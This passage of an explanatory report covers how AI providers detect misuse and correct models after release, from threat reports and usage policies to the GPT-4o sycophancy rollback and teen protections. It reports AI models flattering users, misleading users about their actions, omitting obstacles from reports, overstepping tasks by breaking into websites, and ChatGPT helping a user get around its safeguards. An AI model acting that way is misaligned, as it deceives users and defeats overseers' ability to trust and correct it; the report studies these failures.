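2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and looks for patterns in the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
3. If the user has committed an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
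4. A small share of cases suggest serious harm in the real world. Staff investigate these in more depth, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Organised misuse usually takes more investigation to find. Investigators connect accounts that seem to belong to one operation, and the provider bans them together. The provider may then publish a threat report, which describes who misused the model and how, and may change a filter or its usage policy to make the same misuse harder to repeat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

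Software alone would struggle to find such networks, because many of their requests are ordinary. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A classifier that checks one message at a time has little of that context.

### Why most flags are false

Investigators are also needed because serious misuse is rare. OpenAI's account of its process gives no error rates, so the figures in this example are assumed and only illustrate the arithmetic.

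Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning violence. If its automated system flags 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 95 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1 flag in 1,050 is correct.

In general, let b be the share of accounts that are dangerous (the base rate), s the share of dangerous accounts that the system flags, and f the share of harmless accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]. When b is much smaller than f, nearly all flags are false. Making the system more sensitive hardly helps, because catching all 100 dangerous accounts would add just five correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless account in a million.

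In a hypothetical example with two added rounds of human review, staff keep 90% of the dangerous cases and dismiss 99% of the harmless ones in each round.

| Stage | Dangerous accounts remaining | Harmless accounts remaining | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| First human review | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Deeper investigation | 77 | 10 | 88% |

The reviewers turn an almost useless list into a fairly good one, but they also wrongly clear 18 dangerous users whom the software had flagged and report ten harmless people to the police. At five minutes a flag, the first round alone would take more than 8,000 hours. Real results would probably be worse, because the example treats the errors at each stage as independent, when a violent short story that the classifier wrongly flags may also mislead a hurried reviewer.

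A much larger share of flags is correct when the misuse is common. If 1 account in 1,000 sent spam, about half the flags from an equally accurate system would be correct. A provider can therefore reasonably let software block spam by itself, especially since a wrongly blocked message does little damage, but a person should decide whether to call the police.

### Two threat reports

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It published a report on the campaign, which it called GTG-1002, in November. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers divided the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own and claimed to be doing legitimate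 security testing.

During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. It also expanded its detection and developed new classifiers for this kind of attack. Some outside security researchers complained that the report lacked technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let them check its claims or search their own systems for the same intruders. They had to take the attribution and the estimate of the AI's share of the work largely on trust.

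OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 covered two "false front" operations, which hid behind people or organisations that seemed independent. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the Russian operation ran a fake research body that mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Local people interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. If those dates are right, it had been placing articles for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it.

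OpenAI could see much of the Russian operation because the operators used ChatGPT to write their internal reports. Those reports were not very reliable, since the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had no part in them, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed. OpenAI still rated the operation five on a six-point scale of impact, its first rating that high, because there was evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result.

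OpenAI banned the accounts behind both operations. It also shared information with the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Neither outlet mentions a new filter or rule. OpenAI may not have needed one, since it had already been banning covert campaigns under its existing policy.

Outsiders can check the public parts of such a report by reading the articles, asking editors about the supposed journalists and looking up what the politicians said. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* did some of this for an earlier case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described that case in August 2026. It involved accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. The Council noted that the institute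 still listed UNICEF as a partner although UNICEF denied the partnership. The institute disputed Le Monde's reporting on OpenAI's findings.

The accounts and prompts remain private. In October, OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them. Outsiders also can't tell how many operations the company missed, so a rise in reports could mean more misuse or better detection.

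Providers may also have a stake in the subject of a report. In June 2026, OpenAI described foreign campaigns that exploited American opposition to data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was not a neutral party, because it was raising money to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI seems to have been restrained, since it rated the campaigns one and two on the same scale and did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition.

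### Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026

Threat reports can lead to new rules, and the clearest published example is Anthropic's latest usage policy. In its *Usage Policy* of June 2024, Anthropic had promised updates "as we learn about unanticipated risks from our users". It announced the new version on 8 October 2026, and the policy took effect on 12 November. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* and Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describe the main changes, which tighten some rules and loosen others.

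| Subject | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive campaigns | One section replaces scattered rules and covers commercial as well as political deception | Clearer, with some new wording |
| Elections | No more blanket ban on personalised voter targeting; deceptive targeting is still banned | Looser |
| Weapons | The ban expressly covers control software, components and the arming of drones | Tighter |
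| Surveillance | No tracking of people without consent, and no advice to police on whom to investigate or charge | Tighter |
| High-risk uses | The list has 11 areas and no longer includes automated publishing | Looser for publishers |
| Physical equipment | Operators must be able to monitor and stop dangerous machines, which must stay safe if Claude disconnects | New |
| Abuse of models | No sustained and needless cruelty towards Claude | New |

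The section on deceptive campaigns draws on cases in Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. In one, a French advertising agency ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local news outlets. It used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles for automatic publication, in around 20 languages, with links meant to raise the sites' search rankings. Anthropic removed the account and banned the organisation. The new policy forbids customers from planting material with a false origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers, and gives the example of a network of sites that pose as unrelated.

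Anthropic had already banned fake news sites, so the agency was probably breaking the old policy. The new wording mainly makes it harder for a customer to argue that commercial deception is different from political propaganda. Its reach is also limited, because an agency that loses access to Claude can try another company's model. Most of the articles got little attention from readers, and the September report does not say whether they improved the sites' rankings.

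According to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*, Anthropic explained its weapons rule by saying that people had repeatedly tried to use Claude to develop control software for weapons.

The change to high-risk uses is harder to explain. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review Claude's recommendations, and requires customers to tell the people affected that AI was involved. It says those requirements have not changed. But it removed automatically generating and publishing content from the list of high-risk uses, and didn't mention this in its announcement. Perhaps the company decided that the problem was deception rather than automation, which would fit the rest of the revision. But the removal came a month after a threat report about thousands of automatically published articles, so Anthropic should have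 briefly explained it.

The rule on physical equipment looks more like preparation for a new use than a response to known misuse. The rule on cruelty is the only one meant to protect the model. In August 2025, more than a year before it had this rule, Anthropic let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations. This was part of its research into whether AI systems might have welfare, a question on which it calls itself highly uncertain. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reported that ending conversations will remain the main way of enforcing the rule, and that Anthropic has not fully defined abuse. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt.

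Some revisions change nothing in substance. Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement in a revision that took effect in September 2025, but said in its *Usage policy update* that the same uses remained allowed and prohibited. The published rules also don't apply equally to all customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has allowed the company to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

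### OpenAI's rules on violence after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's revision began with a ChatGPT account that its monitoring systems flagged in June 2025 for content linked to violence. The company banned the account. According to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

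OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a report to the police, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives the company's reasons for a high threshold: an unannounced police visit can be distressing, and reports raise privacy concerns. These reasons are serious, and the company had applied its rule as written. But a user who is planning an attack may not tell a chatbot when or where it will happen, so a rule that requires clear signs that an attack is imminent will miss some of the worst cases.

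Later that month OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that it would report the same account if it discovered it now. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes the new criteria, under which OpenAI can report users even if they don't discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural specialists help to assess difficult cases. The formal standard is still an imminent and credible risk, but staff can now infer such a risk from less evidence.

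The letter said that OpenAI had refined its criteria over the previous several months. If it changed them before 10 February, nobody applied the new criteria in time to the account it had banned in June. A provider that lowers a threshold could also recheck old borderline cases, which is far less work than reviewing new flags.

The shooter had also evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company promised to get better at detecting returning users and to give Canadian police a direct contact. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments.

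In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). An American journalist who had published some of the shooter's conversations found that ChatGPT had helped the shooter get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If so, the failure was in the model's answers as well as in the decision not to call the police.

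On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits that it would introduce over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* lists the main ones. ChatGPT can end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers obtained them. It will also withhold practical information on weapons from teenagers, even when a question appears harmless. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* adds that signs of possible violence in a user's recent conversations can make ChatGPT more cautious about questions that seem innocent.

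These limits avoid part of the base-rate problem. OpenAI can withhold details of past attacks from everyone without identifying which users are dangerous, though historians and journalists then lose some useful answers. Pausing an account or closing a conversation does require a judgement about the user, but a mistake does far less harm than a mistaken police report, so the company can act on weaker evidence.

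Anthropic and OpenAI were correcting different failures. Anthropic rewrote its rules for customers because it had found them doing things that the rules covered badly or in scattered places. OpenAI already prohibited violence and had banned the user, so it most needed to change the rule for its own staff. Anthropic's threat report gives outsiders some evidence for judging its revision. OpenAI had strong evidence that its old threshold had failed once, but one case can't show how far to lower it. The company was also under pressure from two governments.

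### Privacy and wrongful reports

Each false flag can lead to a stranger reading a private conversation. In the example above, staff would look into about 100,000 harmless accounts to find 95 dangerous ones. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of leaks, but the user has still lost some privacy. People who know that staff may read their conversations may stop asking about violent thoughts, including people who would have benefited from being steered towards help.

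A wrongful police report does more damage. In August 2025, OpenAI described its referrals to police in *Helping people when they need it most* and said it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Futurism objected to the remaining referrals because reviewers have to judge a user's tone, OpenAI has to work out where the user is, and someone could pose as another person and make threats in order to send armed police to that person's home. More careful reading would not reliably catch this impersonation, because the threat would look real and only the name would be false.

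Anthropic also reports users. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a sharply hostile article that cites The Verge, the company gave a Florida customer's messages to the police in September 2026, and she now faces up to 15 years in prison on a charge of making written threats. A provider's decision to report a user can therefore have serious legal consequences, though the charge does not settle whether she was dangerous.

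The main argument for detection is the harm that a missed attack can do. Eight months before eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had a warning that some of its staff took seriously. The police might not have been able to prevent the attack, but they had no chance to try. OpenAI says it made more than 200 reports of imminent threats in the third quarter of 2026 and that these helped foil violent plans, according to Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026). It has not said how many plans were foiled.

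Deciding how far to lower the threshold is harder than deciding whether to have one. Suppose that in the last round of the example, investigators used more flexible criteria, which kept 98% of the dangerous cases but dismissed only 90% of the harmless ones. They would report 84 dangerous people instead of 77, and 100 harmless people instead of 10. Seven more chances to prevent an attack may well justify 90 more frightening police visits to harmless people. The case for the change would be much weaker if most of the seven would never have acted, or if some of the visits ended in violence. To judge this well, a provider needs to find out what happened after its reports.

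OpenAI has promised some of the evidence in a Community Safety Report. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. TecnoAndroid says it will contain anonymised examples, data and the measures taken. The number of reports to police would be of little use by itself, since better detection and more mistakes would both raise it. Readers would also need to know how many reports the police considered well founded, how many bans OpenAI reversed on appeal, and how many attackers had accounts that OpenAI had dismissed or never flagged. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

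## How is bad model behaviour found and corrected after release?

A model can do harm even when its user means well and breaks no rule. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so that it pleased people at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

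OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure twice. The longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), describes how the company trained, reviewed and repaired the model. The software developer Willison (2025), in a piece of the same title, compared it to a good report on a service outage.

### How the update went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, it trained the model further, first on ideal answers written by people or other models, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

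The score combines several reward signals, separate measures of whether an answer is, for example, correct, helpful, safe or popular with users. In simplified form, the total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight OpenAI gives it. If OpenAI adds a signal or changes a weight, a different answer may come out on top.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

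OpenAI published no weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two planned changes each give the flattering answer 2 extra points. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 1 point ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

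OpenAI's two explanations differ slightly on the role of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of training and says OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer one describes the signal based on them as an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI may have used them differently, but it didn't explain.

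Training models on users' approval is risky because people like flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models responded to personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they themselves were right. Users also usually give a thumbs-up before they find out whether the advice was any good.

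### Why the review missed it

Results generally looked good on the offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but mainly to track overall progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

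OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the update. But the company judged such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in a test that measured approval, so the A/B test was a poor check on this fault.

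The best warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considered it the biggest mistake. That is easier to say in hindsight, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Still, it could have delayed the launch long enough to find out what was bothering the testers.

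In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to discourage flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that models were meant to act more like "a firm sounding board" than "a sponge that doles out praise". Two months later, OpenAI released a model that flattered users. The company had no test that could have shown this conflict with the Model Spec.

### From rollout to rollback

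OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. In its release note, OpenAI mentioned better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Over the weekend staff monitored use and feedback, and users shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong.

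Late on 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The faulty o4-mini update of June 2025 was easier to detect because it produced more of the content that OpenAI's monitoring tools already flagged. Excessive praise does not break any content rule, so such tools would probably have missed it.

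### Choosing a repair

The times for the first two repairs in this table come from April 2025, and the other two are rough estimates.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt edit | Hours | Conversations in the provider's own app | May fix the fault only partly, or change the tone of unrelated answers |
| Rollback | About a day | Everyone using the faulty version | Removes good changes and restores old faults |
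| New classifier | Days to weeks | Only conversations that it recognises | Misses some cases and interferes with harmless ones |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | All of the model's answers | May worsen other abilities |

A system-prompt edit is a good first response because it is fast and easy to undo. But it does not change the tendencies the model learned in training, and it does not apply when developers use their own instructions through the API.

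A rollback removes the faulty training if the earlier version was acceptable. OpenAI's rollback also removed the update's improvements to memory and problem-solving, and concern about GPT-4o continued. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model. The Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, though such links do not prove causation. The reports concern GPT-4o in general, so they do not show how much safer the restored version was. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time.

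Classifiers work best when a fault is tied to a recognisable subject. OpenAI's router, for example, checked for signs of acute distress. Flattery is harder to detect because it can occur in a conversation about anything. The same praise may be fair for one business plan and reckless for another, so a classifier would have to assess the plan as well as the wording.

Retraining can correct bad behaviour because it changes how the model answers in general. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI then began sending sensitive conversations to the retrained model when users had not chosen a reasoning model, because the retrained model now handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

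But retraining can also introduce new faults, as happened when OpenAI later tried to reduce flattery. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. Luna serves users who are on the free or Go plans or not logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their allowance of GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI left unchanged. An addendum to Luna's system card, described by Infobae, compares the new version with the one released 22 days earlier.

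| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in health tests, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Random variation probably doesn't explain the drop in the mental health score. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score had a similar, independent error, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.97² + 0.97²), or about 1.37, and the 3.05-point drop would be about 2.2 times that.

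OpenAI may have judged that reducing flattery justified somewhat lower accuracy. That could be the wrong choice for a user with a health question, and the people who got the new version as their main model were those who pay little or nothing.

Corrections to a model's tone can also go too far. After users complained that GPT-5 felt "colder" than its predecessor, OpenAI made it warmer within weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February more measured. In March it trained GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

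### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure the problem perfectly. The best evidence that it meant this is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), the model had become more likely to mislead users about its actions and to go beyond what they asked for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up when the work gets difficult.

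That decision followed weeks of reports about OpenAI's agents breaking into websites, so it doesn't show that flattery alone would stop a launch. A month later OpenAI released the Luna update even though hallucination, which was on its list, had become worse. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the system card, these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI did not promise to block every model that got worse in some respect, but its promise set no limit on how much worse a model could get, so outsiders can't easily tell when the company has broken it.

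OpenAI also planned, "in some cases", to let users volunteer for an early "alpha" test. No such test appears in its log of model updates up to August 2026. The company could have run tests without logging them, so there is no good evidence of whether it did.

There is more public evidence of the promised sycophancy tests. OpenAI later said that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, so it had some way of measuring the problem. But its release note for the Luna update of 29 October did not compare flattery before and after, as the specialist site Mixed pointed out. OpenAI's system card for the 7 October versions, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on the related subjects of simulated mental health conversations, hallucination, and performance in cases that users had flagged. The last of these suggests that the company now turns some complaints into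 tests.

OpenAI has not consistently kept its promise to explain known limitations with each incremental update. Only two entries in the log up to August 2026 have a section on limitations, both from June 2025. In one, OpenAI warned that an updated voice mode sometimes produced gibberish or sounds resembling advertisements. In the other, it listed features missing from o3-pro. No entry for a later update to the Instant models has such a section, although these updates are the most similar to the one that failed.

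System cards have partly filled the gap. In August 2026, OpenAI issued one for an incremental release, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most use is at those settings. The card distinguishes the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna from the July versions, which have the same names and which OpenAI kept in some other products. The Luna addendum discloses worse results, and the GPT-6.2 card opens with several worse results, including weaker resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Users now get much more information than they did in April 2025, but those who read only the release notes will miss most of it.

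OpenAI had also promised to announce even subtle changes. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings, because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally did the same at a third. The log lists these reductions under 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. In September the company admitted that it had reported troubling model behaviour sporadically and less often than it should have, according to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*. It then disclosed six cases, including fabricated data and hidden mistakes, and announced a system for tracking and reporting such incidents.

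### Has sycophancy fallen?

Independent tests suggest that OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o, at least in conversations with vulnerable people. According to Digital Trends, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's own tests, which used long simulated conversations about self-harm, about 99% of its newer models' responses followed its safety policies, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

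These tests cover the most dangerous kind of sycophancy but provide little evidence about everyday flattery. The *Science* study examined ordinary personal dilemmas and found that the models had a strong tendency to agree with users. But it compared the models with people, so it cannot show whether newer models are less flattering than older ones.

Progress has not been steady. In OpenAI's data from real use, discussed earlier, answers that encouraged emotional reliance became more than twice as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A provider may have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery, since people may return to a chatbot that pleases them. Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, claiming that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT extremely accommodating in order to keep people using it. The lawsuit doesn't prove this, and OpenAI's account of what happened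 in April 2025 points to poor measurement instead. But that account also shows that the company launched a model largely because users liked it.

### How experience changes the Model Spec

When OpenAI finds a fault, it may need to change the Model Spec, its written description of good behaviour, as well as the model. Sometimes it changes the model first. On 3 October 2025 it released an update to GPT-5 Instant on mental distress. On 27 October it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section that discourages models from isolating users or making them emotionally dependent. The rule against sycophancy, however, already existed in February 2025, before one of its models broke it in April.

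The revision of 29 October 2026 was broader than the one of 18 August, which had made changes such as clarifying how models should treat false premises and adding a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. In October OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency (people's ability to make their own choices), and care. OpenAI said that the document already contained these values and that the new structure was meant to show the reasons for its rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

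| Subject | Change on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Context and memory | A new section asks models to use personal information in proportion and with respect for privacy |
| Human oversight | New guidance asks models to support correction by people |
| Side effects | Limiting and reporting them becomes a rule that users can override |
| Apparent tests | Models must treat side effects as real, even if the setting looks simulated, unless told otherwise |
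| Style | OpenAI removes most of its detailed guidance |
| Name | The document calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" |

The chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority, stays broadly the same. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi regretted that OpenAI had moved the general rule on side effects from root to user level, though the move may make little practical difference. The rule on apparent tests is at root level.

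That rule addresses a danger companies had already seen in use, when models took harmful actions after wrongly concluding that their surroundings were simulated. CNA also linked the revision to scrutiny of OpenAI after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The link is plausible, but OpenAI's changelog does not connect individual rules to incidents.

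The new guidance on context shows how hard it can be to turn a sensible principle into a rule. In one example, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask the user whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant about it without asking. Thezvi agreed with the principle but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with hard cases.

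Removing the style guidance could make flattery harder to control. OpenAI now wants models to adapt their style to each person based on that person's feedback and context. In April 2025, user feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy, and memory made it worse in some cases. OpenAI has tried to prevent a repeat by keeping a firmer rule on objectivity. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not guess that they want one. For example, if a user once mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should still report what both supporters and critics say. This approach will work only if training can teach a model to adapt its tone without changing its account of the facts.

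### From written principle to behaviour

OpenAI is exploring new ways to train its models in the five values, which the models do not yet fully reflect. It has promised to share the results but has given no date.

Some delay is unavoidable, because OpenAI has to turn each principle into training examples, reward signals and tests before a model can learn it reliably. Any of these can go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, but its reward signals encouraged it and no release test measured it.

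OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company now tests models against the Spec. Researchers write prompts for each part of the document with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviews every prompt. A grading model then decides whether each answer complies. It also gets a short note on the main point of the test, for example that the ideal answer is a single haiku and nothing else. OpenAI found that these notes made grading more accurate, even though the Spec should in theory be enough, which suggests that parts of it are still unclear to the models that are supposed to follow it. If OpenAI published scores for each section with every revision, readers could see which principles its models already follow and which they don't yet.

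Thezvi describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as more concerned with character and virtue. CNA saw the new Spec as a move towards Anthropic's approach, since both companies now organise their guidance around values. Thezvi thought the two had moved further apart, because OpenAI had cut back material on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity along with the style guidance. Thezvi has the better case on content, as most of OpenAI's additions tell the model what to do in particular situations. Such rules are easier to test. For example, a provider can check whether a model asks about the peanut allergy. Guidance on character may carry over better to situations that no rule covers, but a provider will find it harder to tell when a model has failed to follow it.

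## Do revised protections work better than the old ones?

A provider can change a safety practice within hours without knowing whether the change helped. The best public evidence comes from ChatGPT, because an outside group gave it the same prompts before and after OpenAI revised its protections for minors.

### From lawsuits to ChatGPT for Teens

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT could not warn parents about a worrying conversation. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*). In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*). Other families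 have sued since, and OpenAI disputes their allegations.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on 16 September, announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18, and said the company would apply its under-18 protections whenever it was unsure. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the company saw signs of self-harm (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). In January 2026, OpenAI said it would start placing users in the under-18 experience automatically.

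OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the next revision on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. The company promised study tools, break reminders, alerts about eating disorders, and a chatbot that would not imply it had feelings. But the new mode partly combined tools from the previous year, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*. Comparing results from before and after the launch therefore measures what the August revision added, but does little to show whether teenagers are safer than they were before parental controls.

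### What Common Sense Media measured

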